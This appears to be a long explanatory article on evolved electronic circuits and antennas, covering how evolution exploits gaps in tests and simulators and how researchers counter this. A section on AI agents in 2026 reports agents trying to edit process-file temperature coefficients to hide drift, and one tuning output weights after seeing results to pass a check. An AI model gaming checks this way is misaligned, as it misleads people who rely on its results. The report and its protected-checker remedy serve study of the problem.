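| Test | Inputs, in order | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| During evolution | 00, 10, 01, 11 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Afterwards | 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The shorter test requires the output to rise once but never to fall. In the longer test, this gate's output fell very slowly. A circuit lowers its output by draining the charge stored there, so a gate with a good path to the supply but a poor one to ground can pass the shorter test. Testing every input change that should change the output catches this fault, but it takes seven steps instead of four, so each simulation runs longer.

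An AND gate had a different weakness. It gave the right output when connected to a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage deteriorated when it had to drive a copy of itself. Each transistor of the type used here has an insulated control terminal that draws almost no steady current, and two other terminals, the source and the drain, that current flows between. Evolution had connected the AND gate's inputs to sources and drains, so it drew current from whatever was driving it. A capacitor stops drawing current once it has charged, so the test did not measure how the AND gate performed under a steady load. For example, if the output behaved like a 3.3-volt source with an internal resistance of 10,000 ohms, a next stage that drew 100 microamps would lower the output by 1 volt.

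The direct remedy is to test each candidate with a copy of itself as the load, which checks both how much current its output can supply and how much its inputs draw. Stoica and colleagues also found that letting evolution connect inputs only to the transistors' control terminals made the search for gates that could drive each other almost ten times shorter.

### Charge that has not leaked away

The third faulty circuit was a NAND gate, which should output 0 only when both inputs are 1. It worked when the inputs changed every few microseconds, but gave wrong answers when Stoica and colleagues simulated it over many seconds. They had evolved several gates like this, which worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge disappeared.

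The insulated control terminal of a transistor acts as a small capacitor. If nothing else holds its voltage in place, the charge on it keeps the transistor on or off for a while and then leaks away, following the same exponential decay as the capacitance that may have timed the pulses in Thompson's tone discriminator. With a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a leakage resistance of 10¹³ ohms, both chosen for illustration, the time constant is

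τ = R × C = 10¹³ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 0.1 seconds

After 5 microseconds, 99.995% of the voltage remains, but after one second only 0.005% does. In a fast test, each change of inputs can renew the charge long before it fades, so the stored voltage has the same effect as a permanent connection. Memory chips deliberately store data this way, but they contain extra circuitry to refresh it many times a second.

Human designers assume that a logic gate should hold its output while its inputs stay the same, but nobody had put this requirement into the fitness function. Testing only with slow signals doesn't solve the problem, because evolution then produces slow gates. Stoica and colleagues recommend testing on both short and long timescales, or running one long simulation in steps short enough to show how fast the gate switches.

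Leftover charge can also mislead a test on real hardware. In *Evolving circuits in seconds*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2002) describe a circuit board that evolved designs on a chip of reconfigurable transistors, testing about 100,000 candidates in tens to hundreds of seconds. They report that memory effects on the chip made some solutions unstable at that speed. A candidate may score well because of a voltage left by the previous one, then fail when loaded on its own, as perhaps happened with Harding and Miller's liquid-crystal display.

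The JPL group dealt with these effects by changing the fitness function and adding tests. One simple test would be to reload the winner after a pause, or after a different candidate. An ordinary SPICE run carries nothing over from the previous candidate, because it calculates a new starting state for each circuit.

### A gate that worked in silicon

To test whether these remedies were enough, Stoica and colleagues evolved a gate and had it manufactured. It acts as a NAND gate at a supply voltage of 3.3 volts and as a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, at 1.8 volts. They knew of no conventional design that did this. The evolved circuit has six transistors. The usual way of getting both functions is to combine a NAND gate, a NOR gate and a selector controlled by a separate signal, which takes 14 transistors according to *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using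 a Special Circuit Simulator* (Žaloudek and Sekanina, 2008).

Evolution chose the connections, types and sizes of the transistors. Three of the remedies applied throughout the search:

- The test included every change of inputs that should alter the output.
- Inputs could connect only to control terminals.
- Each simulation covered 1.5 seconds, long enough to expose gates that relied on stored charge.

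Simulating the gate with a copy of itself as the load took too much computing time, so Stoica and colleagues did this only with the finished design. They also evolved the circuit at one temperature and at the exact supply voltages, using a simplified transistor model. Afterwards they checked it with the manufacturer's full model, at −20 °C and 200 °C, and with the supply voltage 10% too high and 10% too low. It passed all these tests and also worked with the transistor models of a second manufacturing process.

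They then had the circuit made in a 0.5-micrometre process. The chip performed both functions, and its responses to all the input sequences closely matched the simulation. According to Stoica and colleagues, this was the first custom-made chip to contain a circuit whose connections were evolved.

The result supports their diagnosis, because SPICE predicted the gate's behaviour well once the tests were broad enough. But the evidence comes from one small circuit, and the agreement was judged by comparing waveforms by eye, without error figures. The group also did not manufacture a comparison gate evolved without the remedies. Four years later, Žaloudek and Sekanina wrote that the group's gate was still the only evolved gate of this switchable type that anyone had fabricated.

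Thorough testing is also much harder for larger circuits. McConaghy and Gielen estimate the cost for a more typical analogue design. They assume eight combinations of temperature, supply voltage and similar conditions, ten random samples of manufacturing variation for each, and one minute per simulation, or ten minutes with the parasitic effects of the layout. That makes 800 minutes per candidate. A search through 100 million candidates on 1,000 computers would take

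800 × 100,000,000 / 1,000 = 80,000,000 minutes

or about 152 years. The computers they had in mind were the 1-gigahertz machines of 2005, but they also expected newer chips to need more detailed simulation, which would use up some of the gains in speed.

### Designs that take advantage of the model

Wider tests don't help if the simulator is wrong. McConaghy and Gielen, who had worked on commercial design software, write that "SPICE can lie" because of inaccurate transistor models, missing parasitic effects and convergence failures, in which the simulator doesn't settle on a consistent set of voltages.

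One known defect in transistor models occurs at the boundary between operating regions, for example between barely conducting and fully on. The calculated behaviour may change too abruptly at the boundary, so an amplifier operating there could in principle appear to have a gain that no real transistor would give it. Experienced designers avoid these boundaries, but an evolutionary algorithm won't unless the fitness function penalizes circuits that operate there.

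McConaghy and Gielen call a design a cheat if it measures well but proves useless when inspected. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. The engineer can add a rule against such shapes and repeat the search, but only after noticing the problem. Far more cheats are possible when the search can connect components in any way than when it only adjusts their sizes in a circuit drawn by a person.

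John Koza's group at Stanford evolved circuits in simulation, including six that duplicated the functions of circuits patented after 2000. The group used genetic programming to evolve programs that build a circuit step by step, and scored the circuits with a modified version of the SPICE simulator. *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) lists flaws that the group's earlier runs had allowed. Some circuits drew "preposterously large amounts of current", and others had no connection to the input, the output or the power supply. Resistor and capacitor values could span ten orders of magnitude, whereas practical values span about three. The group's later runs heavily penalized circuits with excessive current or missing connections.

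All of these flaws can occur even when SPICE calculates correctly. It can correctly calculate an enormous current, but it doesn't check whether a real supply could provide that current or a real transistor could survive it. Koza and colleagues also describe a problem caused by the scoring alone. If an amplifier's score gives equal weight to gain, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant voltage), a bare wire scores very well because it adds no distortion or bias. Almost any single change to the wire lowers the score, so the search may never reach an amplifier.

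Evolution has probably also exploited outright errors in SPICE, but first-hand reports of a winning circuit that depended on an identified SPICE error are hard to find. Koza and colleagues describe unrealistic candidates and missing requirements, and McConaghy and Gielen warn only in general terms about boundaries between operating regions. Koza's group had few chances to discover SPICE errors by building its designs. Slides from a 2004 talk, Koza, Jones and colleagues' *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, list layout and parasitics among the things the earlier work had not considered.

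Žaloudek and Sekanina wrote a simulator simpler than SPICE that replaces voltages with six signal levels, such as "strong 1" and "weak 1". On one task it ran about 209 times faster than SPICE. They evolved circuits with it and then used SPICE to check the ones that scored perfectly.

| Circuit | Transistors allowed | Runs | Perfect in the fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
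| NAND/NOR gate | 10 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95 | 19 |
| Full adder | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Full adder | 25 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Full adder | 23 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Full adder | 21 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the incorrect NAND/NOR gates failed for only one combination of inputs. The search found many false solutions even though Žaloudek and Sekanina had banned several kinds of connection that designers know to be bad. For the multiplexer, a tighter limit on transistors lowered the share of circuits with perfect scores that also passed the SPICE check from about a half to a fifth. This is probably because few sound circuits are that small, while the flawed simulator still accepts some unsound ones. The adders follow the same pattern, though the numbers are small. SPICE is also a simulator, so the table doesn't show how many of the circuits would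 have worked on a chip.

### A transistor array, simulated and real

Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues did compare SPICE with a chip in an earlier JPL study, *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture* (1999). They built an array of eight transistors joined by 24 electronic switches, which a string of 24 bits opened or closed. They searched for a circuit whose output current rose and fell in a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage increased. They ran the search in SPICE, which took about 20 minutes on a supercomputer, and on the chips, where testing 1,000 candidates took 8.25 seconds.

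The simulated search rediscovered a human-designed circuit and also found unusual circuits that differed from it by two to four switches. In some of these, the control terminals of several transistors had no closed connection to anything. These circuits worked in SPICE because it modeled an open switch as a very large resistor, which let through enough current to influence those terminals.

The searches in simulation and on the chip both used leakage through open switches. On the chip, the switches were themselves transistors, and their leakage evidently did not match that of the resistors in the simulation. According to the study's abstract, only a fraction of the simulated solutions worked on the chip. In the detailed account, the simulated solutions that the group tried failed on the chip, apart from the rediscovered human design, and the solutions evolved on the chip failed in SPICE.

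The circuits evolved on hardware did work on other chips from the same production batch, although circuits evolved on a real chip are usually expected to be tied to it, and simulated ones to work anywhere. Whitley and colleagues moved the iCE40 oscillator to three other chips, and it worked properly on none of them. One difference is that the bell-shaped response depends on steady voltages and currents, whereas an unclocked oscillator depends on tiny delays. The JPL set-up may also have helped. It ran different candidates on four chips in parallel, so a successful design and its offspring probably ran on several chips during the search.

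Stoica and colleagues conclude that only evolution in hardware guarantees a valid solution. Their results support this for the array they built and the simple switch model they used, but they tested few circuits and only one batch of chips. Their own NAND/NOR gate, evolved entirely in simulation, later worked in silicon.

### AI agents and flawed tests in 2026

The same problems have reappeared with AI agents, which are language models that write circuit descriptions, run the simulator and revise their designs over many hours. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Analog Design Bench Team, 2026) set agents 50 design tasks in the ngspice simulator. During trials, reviewers caught agents trying to change the temperature coefficients, which determine how components change as they warm up, in the files that describe the manufacturing process. Setting these coefficients to zero would make a circuit's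 temperature drift disappear in simulation without improving the circuit.

In response, the team sent only the finished circuit to a separate, protected copy of the simulator, which ran between 11 and 2,083 checks on it. The requirements were public, but the agent could not see or alter the checks. One agent submitted output transistors so large that the model no longer applied, and ngspice found no stable set of voltages. The submission failed because a missing result never counts as a pass. Feldt's aircraft simulator lacked this safeguard, and an overflow could register as a perfect landing. The team still warns that a circuit that passes may not be ready to manufacture, since most tasks set no limit on component size and none includes the layout.

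*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) reports a false pass that came from the layout stage. An AI agent designed an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. The converter needed a ratio of signal to noise and distortion of at least 60 decibels, where every 10 decibels means a factor of ten in power. After the agent had drawn the layout, a program calculated the stray resistances and capacitances of the wiring and added them to the netlist. The simulation then gave 66.99 decibels, which was oddly good because the circuit had reached only 65.99 without any wiring effects.

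The program had replaced the capacitance between signal wires with capacitance to ground. Capacitance to ground mostly slows a signal down, while capacitance between two wires lets a change on one disturb the other. With this coupling restored, the converter scored 57.67 decibels and failed. Relative to the signal, the noise and distortion were about 8.6 times as strong as in the first simulation. A second AI agent, assigned to check results independently, helped uncover the error.

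The design agent then traced the fault by removing one type of stray effect at a time. The converter compares its input with voltages set by a bank of small capacitors, whose values must keep exact ratios. Capacitors with longer wires picked up more stray coupling, 0.67 femtofarads instead of 0.36 in the worst case, and this upset the ratios. The agent rearranged the capacitors to make their coupling nearly equal, which raised the final score to 63.71 decibels.

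Other false passes in the same project were unrelated to the physics. One block of logic passed the check that compares the layout with the circuit diagram, although some of its connections were missing. In another design, an agent reached 61.8 decibels by choosing how to weight the output bits after seeing the result, which a real chip could not do without calibration. With the standard weights, the design scored 59.90 decibels and narrowly failed. Yoshioka's figures all come from simulation and leave out electrical noise and random differences between components.

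## How can evolved circuits be made to work across devices and conditions?

Just as JPL gave its simulated gates broader tests, an experimenter can score each candidate circuit on several real chips, at several temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that works on only one chip or in one set of conditions scores badly. Thompson tried this after a light bulb and an open window disrupted his tone discriminator. Other groups scored circuits partly in simulation, limited what the search could use, or ran the search again whenever a circuit stopped working.

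### Five chips at the limits

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, used an apparatus he named the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley recount in *On Evolvable Hardware* that he first listed seven conditions that affected the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He called the permitted range of all seven the operational envelope. He then evolved the final population of the original experiment further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of this envelope.

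Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley add that nothing guaranteed correct behaviour everywhere inside the envelope. Five chips are also a small sample of a production line. If one chip in ten had a property that upset the circuit, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five randomly chosen chips included none of them. The search adapts to the chips it runs on, so good scores on those chips are only weak evidence that the circuit will work on others. Testing on chips that were not used during evolution is a fairer check.

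In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) again tested circuits under a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that evolution could use or ignore. The robust circuit used the clock, which ticks 300 times in 50 microseconds and 3,000 times in 500, regardless of the chip's temperature. The original discriminator could measure time only with its own components, which drifted.

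Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation in PSPICE behaved exactly like the real circuit. No simulation had reproduced the original discriminator. The search had therefore found a circuit that digital logic could fully describe, although no rule required this. The simulated waveforms still contained many transient signals. Thompson suggested that evolution can find circuits that are digital enough to be robust but outside the range of digital designs that people explore.

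It is hard to say how much of this success came from the varied tests and how much from the clock. The 1998 population evolved without a clock and still gained some robustness, so the tests helped even on their own. But varied tests can favour a stable time reference only if one is available to the search.

### Average or worst case?

An experimenter who tests a candidate under several conditions has to combine the results into one score. With n conditions and a score f for each, the two simplest ways are

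average score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

worst-case score = the smallest of f₁, f₂, …, fₙ

They can choose different designs, as these invented figures show.

| Design | Cold chip | Warm chip | Hot chip | Low voltage | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
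| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A has the higher average score although it is nearly useless at low voltage, so a manufacturer would want to rank the designs by worst-case score, which puts B first. If the highest possible score is 1, a design that averages M over n conditions can score as little as 1 − n(1 − M) in one of them. An average of 0.95 over five conditions therefore guarantees at least 0.75 in each, but over 20 conditions it allows total failure in one.

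The worst-case score can't distinguish C from D. D is much better, but both fail at low voltage, so both score zero and selection doesn't favor D. This matters early in a run, when nearly every candidate fails at least one test and the search depends on rewarding partial progress, as Thompson's original run did. One remedy is to start with the average score and switch to the worst case once the best designs work at least a little in every test. The worst-case score is also more sensitive to noise, because a single bad reading can give a good design a low score.

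Either way, each added condition multiplies the number of tests. If each of Thompson's seven conditions had only two extreme values, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations. At five seconds per test, a population of 50 would need almost nine hours per generation on one chip, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) thought full testing would take too long for all but simple cases, especially where a circuit had to qualify for space or military use.

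They also describe a scheme of Thompson's that requires less testing, in which different candidates run on different chips or on different areas of one chip. Each candidate needs only one test, but its descendants are likely to run on the other chips or areas later. Stoica and colleagues objected that the winning circuit still might not work on a new chip.

### Between the tested conditions

More tests reduce the risk of an unpleasant surprise, but no finite number of them can settle how a circuit behaves under conditions nobody tried. Suppose an engineer measures a circuit at 0, 30 and 60 °C and finds the correct output voltage each time. The error at temperature T might be zero throughout, but it might also be

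error = 0.0001 × T × (T − 30) × (T − 60) volts

This formula gives an error of zero at all three tested temperatures and about 1 volt at 15 °C. A fourth measurement at 15 °C would rule it out, but multiplying it by (T − 15) gives a new formula that passes all four tests and fails at some other temperature.

To judge how a circuit behaves between the tested conditions, an engineer needs to know something about it besides its test results. Suppose the error can't change by more than 0.01 volts per degree. Then a circuit that is correct at 0, 30 and 60 °C is never more than 0.15 volts off in between. An engineer can often derive such a limit from the circuit diagram of a conventional amplifier, but an unclocked evolved circuit may have no such limit. Whitley and colleagues' oscillator, for instance, did not drift gradually when they heated it.

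The same problem arises with input signals. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 input pins, which has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs. At a million tests per second, trying each once would take about 38 billion years.

They also describe experiments by Miller and Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. There are 64 possible inputs, and when the test used only some of them, the evolved circuits did not handle the rest correctly. Drawing a new random selection in every generation did not help. Miller and Thomson had more success with circuits that calculate square roots, provided the missing cases affected only the least significant digits.

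Thompson's circuits generalized better across temperatures than these multipliers did across inputs. This is likely because a circuit's physics is similar at 30 °C and 31 °C, so a circuit's success at one temperature is evidence that it will work at the next, whereas logic that computes 3 × 5 correctly may still get 3 × 6 wrong.

### Half in simulation, half on the chip

A simulation can test a circuit under conditions that would take too long to set up in a laboratory, provided it models the circuit correctly. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen therefore proposed mixtrinsic evolution, which scores candidates partly in a simulator and partly on real hardware. The method assumes that the chip and the simulator have different loopholes. A circuit scores badly in the simulator if it relies on a physical effect the model omits, and badly on the chip if it relies on an error in the model.

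They tested the idea on an AND gate, using one cell of JPL's transistor array. Every run had 30 candidates and 30 generations.

| Where candidates ran | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | about 20 | the best-scoring circuit shown failed on the chip; another worked |
| Chip only | about 20 | the circuit shown worked on the chip but failed in simulation |
| Both, with the two scores averaged | 5 | the best circuits behaved similarly in both |
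| One or the other, chosen at random | 5 | the best circuits behaved similarly in both |

For the mixed runs, they checked the best six circuits of the final generation in both places.

The random version needs half as many tests as the averaged one. A circuit that works only on the chip may score well in one generation, but about half its offspring then go to the simulator and score badly. The chance that a line of descent avoids the simulator for ten generations is 1 in 1,024. The experimenter can change the odds, for instance by sending more candidates to the chip if it is faster.

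Stoica and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was only empirical. Ten short runs with one small gate show that the method can work, but they did not test their suggestion that such circuits would move more easily to other chips. Mixing also gives no protection against a weakness that the simulator and the chip share. For example, a gate that passes because the test never requires its output to fall would pass in both.

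The method eliminates any circuit that depends on physics missing from the model, so it rules out some designs that free evolution could find. Stoica and colleagues were aware of this and also tried the reverse, rewarding circuits that scored high on the chip and low in simulation. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked only on the chip. An experimenter could use this version to look for useful effects that the simulator leaves out.

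### Limits on what the search may use

Mixtrinsic evolution lets the search find bad circuits and then gives them low scores. Another approach is to prevent the search from building them. Gordon and Bentley explain that digital design works this way. If a designer makes each part of a circuit wait for the others to settle, the chip's manufacturer guarantees that they will settle in time within a stated range of temperatures and voltages, so the designer needn't test each condition.

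Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, applied such a rule to a Lattice GAL16V8, an early programmable logic chip. The chip would fail after roughly 10,000 reprogrammings, so a run as long as Thompson's, with 250,000 tests, would have worn out about 25 chips. The group used a logic simulator instead and banned feedback, so no gate's output could return to its own input through other gates. Without feedback, the final output depends only on the present inputs. Slower gates delay that output but don't change it, so a circuit can't pass the simulated test by exploiting errors in the simulated delays.

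The group evolved a multiplexer in this way, and later a simple machine with four internal states. The ban on feedback loops would have ruled out Thompson's discriminator, which consisted largely of them.

Ready-made modules are another common restriction. In *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) compares chips built from larger blocks with the Heidelberg array he used, which has 256 individually configurable transistor cells. Larger blocks lead quickly to robust solutions if the problem suits them, but the search can't go beyond the structures they allow. Single transistors leave more room for discovery but also for parasitic effects.

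Trefzer kept the single transistors and changed how the algorithm varied them, hoping for circuits that people could understand and transfer to other technologies. He could draw clear diagrams of some of the results. He also simulated evolved circuits at three levels of detail: with plain transistors, with the resistance of the array's switches added, and with all of its configuration circuitry. Comparing these levels helps to locate a hidden dependence; for example, a circuit that works only when the simulation includes the switches is using them as components.

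Some restrictions are only preferences, such as favouring small circuits. Gordon and Bentley report that Iwata and colleagues used this preference to evolve pattern recognizers that handled unfamiliar patterns better. JPL set a stricter rule, under which a gate's inputs could connect only to control terminals. The rule prevented a specific known fault, but evolution could still find an unusual design.

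### Starting again on the same device

All these methods aim for one design that works everywhere. The alternative is to evolve a separate circuit on each device, and to repeat the process if necessary. JPL tried this because a spacecraft on Venus would have to work at more than 460 °C, and no technician could go there to replace a failing part.

NASA Tech Briefs describes a simulated AND gate, evolved for 27 °C, whose output became increasingly faulty as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A second search at 180 °C produced a gate that behaved almost correctly. In *Evolvable hardware solutions for extreme temperature electronics*, Stoica, Keymeulen and Zebulum (2001) describe evolving simulated AND gates that worked at 320 °C, where a conventional design failed. They also restored the function of a real prototype chip at 250 °C.

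*High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes the hardware experiments in more detail. The researchers used a newer transistor array with 64 cells and heated it with a jet of hot compressed air, directed through a small hole in a ceramic shield to keep the surrounding parts cooler. They evolved each circuit at room temperature, heated the chip until the circuit failed, and then restarted the search at the higher temperature. Many tests took less than two milliseconds, and a run of 100 to 200 generations took about 20 seconds.

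| Circuit | Cells evolved | Temperature | After the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, which passes only half of each wave | 2 | 280 °C | restored, with a slightly larger error |
| Amplifier that doubles a signal | 3, around a conventional amplifier | 245 °C | restored |
| Filter that passes 1 kHz and weakens 10 kHz | 10 | 230 °C | partly restored |

The new search only partly restored the filter. At room temperature, the filter had amplified the 1 kHz tone by 3 decibels and left the 10 kHz tone 14 decibels weaker than the 1 kHz tone, a factor of 25 in power. At 230 °C, it weakened the 1 kHz tone by 12 decibels, and the difference between the tones shrank to 4 decibels, or a factor of 2.5. After the new search, it amplified the 1 kHz tone by 1 decibel, but the difference between the tones reached only 7 decibels, or a factor of 5.

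Above 280 °C, recovery became impossible on this chip. Leakage currents grew so large that the switches acted as fixed, partly closed resistors regardless of the control voltage, so the algorithm could no longer change the circuit. Keymeulen and colleagues also point out that the processor running the algorithm stayed at room temperature. On Venus it would be as hot as everything else unless the spacecraft cooled it. The device also needs test signals and a reliable way to measure its output. If the measuring equipment drifts in the heat, the search will produce a circuit that suits the faulty readings.

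Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues began to address this gap in *Re-configurable Electronics Behavior Under Extreme Thermal Environment*. They successfully operated both the transistor array and a commercial digital FPGA between −193 and +120 °C, a range more relevant to the Moon and Mars. *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* presents the approach as a way to avoid the added weight and power use of shielding, insulation and spare parts.

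A circuit evolved at 280 °C may fail again when the chip cools. NASA Tech Briefs suggests evolving several circuits, each for a small part of the temperature range, and Keymeulen and colleagues suggest storing good configurations in memory before launch. Switching to a stored circuit is faster than searching for a new one, but it works only if somebody anticipated the conditions and the chip has not aged much since.

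Keeping the whole population may also help. Gordon and Bentley describe Layzell's finding that when a fault disabled the best circuit, another member of the population sometimes still worked. These circuits often contained remnants of an earlier, quite different design that had once been the best. Thompson had also found a usable runner-up after moving his population to another part of the chip.

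Manufacturers can apply the same idea more cautiously by adjusting a conventional design after production. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and colleagues (2006) on clock skew, which occurs when a clock signal reaches different parts of a chip at different times. Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds and a signal needs 9 nanoseconds to travel from one storage element to the next. If the clock reaches the second element 2 nanoseconds early, the signal has only 8 nanoseconds to arrive, and the chip reads the wrong value. Delaying the clock to that element by 2 nanoseconds fixes the fault. A genetic algorithm can search for suitable delays on each finished chip.

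Here the search can change only the timing, not the logic that engineers designed and checked. Gordon and Bentley describe a comparable use in mobile telephones, where evolution tuned analogue filters to correct for variations in their components. This allowed the manufacturer to use cheaper parts and discard fewer chips. Both uses take advantage of the dependence on a particular chip, but they require testing every chip individually.

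### Free or constrained evolution?

*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) proposes that conventional design methods never consider most of the possible circuits. Thompson argues for removing constraints on this basis, since evolution can explore some of the circuits those methods miss. Whitley and colleagues add that treating every chip as identical wastes any useful properties its imperfections might have.

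The best-known evidence that evolved circuits can be more efficient is the small size of the tone discriminator. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova, in *Open-Ended Evolution to Discover Analogue Circuits for Beyond Conventional Applications*, write that it uses 10 to 100 times less silicon than a conventional design of the same performance. That comparison overstates the evolved circuit's advantage, because a conventional circuit would also work on other chips and across a wider temperature range. A fair comparison would be between a robust evolved circuit and a conventional one that met the same requirements.

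There is better evidence that evolution finds designs engineers would not, but some of it comes from constrained evolution, which produced new circuits that didn't need unmodelled physics. Miller and colleagues evolved adders and multipliers in simulation from ordinary logic gates, and some used fewer gates than the usual designs. JPL's six-transistor NAND/NOR gate evolved under several restrictions and worked in silicon. Thompson and Layzell's clocked circuit was also unusual, but a digital simulation could reproduce it.

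Critics' strongest objection is that evolved circuits are hard to verify. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* argues that a circuit nobody fully understands is hard or even impossible to check completely. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen similarly argue that if a circuit fails in simulation, engineers can't explore how it behaves outside the test conditions. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of the tone discriminator partly answers this objection, because it gave good grounds for trusting the circuit over long periods even though part of the mechanism remained unexplained. But the analysis took two specialists a great deal of work on 32 cells, and it could not predict how the circuit would behave on a new chip.

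Most of the evidence from unclocked circuits supports the critics on portability. The Bell Labs oscillators, Thompson's discriminator and the iCE40 oscillator all behaved differently when moved. However, JPL's bell-shaped circuits worked on other chips, and the Evolvatron showed that selection can reduce the problem. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova describe a compromise that several groups have adopted, in which they first search freely for a new design and then make it more robust. Thompson's 1998 experiment followed this order. The approach works only if the search can get from the fragile circuit to a robust one.

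Size is a harder problem. Sapargaliyev and Kalganova list the largest analogue circuits that various groups had evolved by about 2010. The largest evolved on real hardware had 36 components. The largest evolved in simulation was a 64-component square-root circuit from Koza's group, until Sapargaliyev and Kalganova evolved a circuit with 138. They did this by reusing parts of earlier solutions and evolving the circuit in stages, both of which restrict the search. Trefzer mentions for comparison that a commercial processor of 2006 had more than half a billion transistors. The comparison is unfair to analogue design, since a useful amplifier may need only a few dozen transistors.

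Faster testing would help with some tasks. Koza's group needed 43.6 million evaluations to evolve an arithmetic circuit with 26 components. That many evaluations would take almost seven years at the five seconds each of Thompson's tests took, but about a day at JPL's two milliseconds. A circuit that has to respond to slow signals benefits less, because each test must last long enough for the signal to arrive. Testing every candidate on several chips and at several temperatures also lengthens the search.

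## Can an antenna evolved in a simulator be trusted?

Antennas should be easier to evolve in simulation than circuits, because a wire antenna has no transistors that drift as they warm up or differ between batches. Linden (1997) explains in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* that a wire antenna's behaviour depends only on its shape and its size relative to the wavelength. If the solver handles the shape correctly, little else can go wrong. But the standard solvers handle only some shapes correctly, and an evolutionary algorithm tries all kinds of shapes, including those the solvers get wrong.

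### Cutting the wire into segments

Most of the early evolved antennas were simulated with versions of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC), a program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. NEC has to account for the way currents in different parts of an antenna affect each other. A transmitter drives a current in one part, and the field from that current drives currents in all the other parts, whose own fields then affect the first current.

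NEC finds all the currents at once by the method of moments. Pitzer (2006), in *A Platform for Antenna Optimization with Numerical Electromagnetics Code*, gives the steps:

1. Divide the wires into N short segments, and give each an unknown current, I₁ to I_N.
2. For every pair of segments, calculate f(m, n), which describes how strongly a current in segment n affects segment m.
3. Write one equation for each segment m, where E_m is the field applied to it from outside:

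f(m, 1) × I₁ + f(m, 2) × I₂ + … + f(m, N) × I_N = E_m

4. Solve the N equations for the currents, then add up the fields that these currents send in each direction.

An invented example with two wires shows how the equations work, although the real coefficients are complex numbers. A 10-volt source drives the first wire, and nothing drives the second:

50 × I₁ + 20 × I₂ = 10

20 × I₁ + 50 × I₂ = 0

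The solution is about 0.24 amps in the first wire and −0.10 in the second. Wires that are closer together affect each other more. If the 20 rises to 49, the currents become 5.05 and −4.95 amps. With 49.5 instead of 49, they are 10.05 and −9.95, so an error of 1% in one coefficient roughly doubles the current. When wires nearly touch, a small error in the solver can therefore change a design's score a lot.

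### Rules for a valid simulation

NEC keeps the calculation fast by assuming that wires are thin and that current flows only along them. Section II of the user's guide for NEC-2, the public-domain version, explains where these assumptions fail.

| Rule | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Segments should be shorter than about a tenth of a wavelength | The model is too coarse to follow the current |
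| Segments should be longer than about a thousandth of a wavelength | Numerical errors grow |
| A segment should be at least eight times as long as the wire's radius, for errors below 1% | False oscillations can appear in the current |
| Connected wires should meet only at the ends of segments | The program lets no current pass between them |
| Wires should not meet at such a sharp angle that they overlap | The results are meaningless |

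Engineers normally check a simulation by dividing the model more finely and seeing whether the answer changes. Here that can make the results less accurate, because very short segments break the third rule. NEC-2 has an option that allows shorter, thicker segments, and according to *Appreciating EK*, it makes the results agree again with those of the later NEC-4.

Dividing the wires more finely also fails to expose the error NEC-2 makes where a thin wire joins a thick one. According to a 2020 manual from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, NEC-2 converged to the wrong solution at such steps. In *Within the Lines*, Cebik modelled a dipole, a straight antenna fed in the middle, that thickened towards the centre. Its gain should have stayed at about 2.13 dBi, but NEC-2 calculated 2.14 dBi for a slight taper and 2.82 dBi for a strong one.

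Gain compares the power an antenna sends in one direction with the power it would send that way if it radiated the same input power equally in all directions. It is measured in dBi, a decibel scale on which 0 means the two are equal. The strongly tapered dipole appeared to send 17% more power than it really would. An algorithm rewarded for gain and able to choose the diameters would keep thickening the middle of the wire.

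The way a simulator models the ground can mislead a search even more. Cebik compared NEC-2 with the simpler program MININEC for a horizontal dipole at various heights above average soil.

| Height in wavelengths | Gain in MININEC | Gain in NEC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.4 dBi | 1.2 dBi |
| 0.10 | 8.4 dBi | 5.1 dBi |
| 0.15 | 7.7 dBi | 6.4 dBi |
| 0.20 | 7.0 dBi | 6.5 dBi |
| 0.25 | 6.2 dBi | 6.2 dBi |
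| 0.30 | 5.9 dBi | 6.1 dBi |

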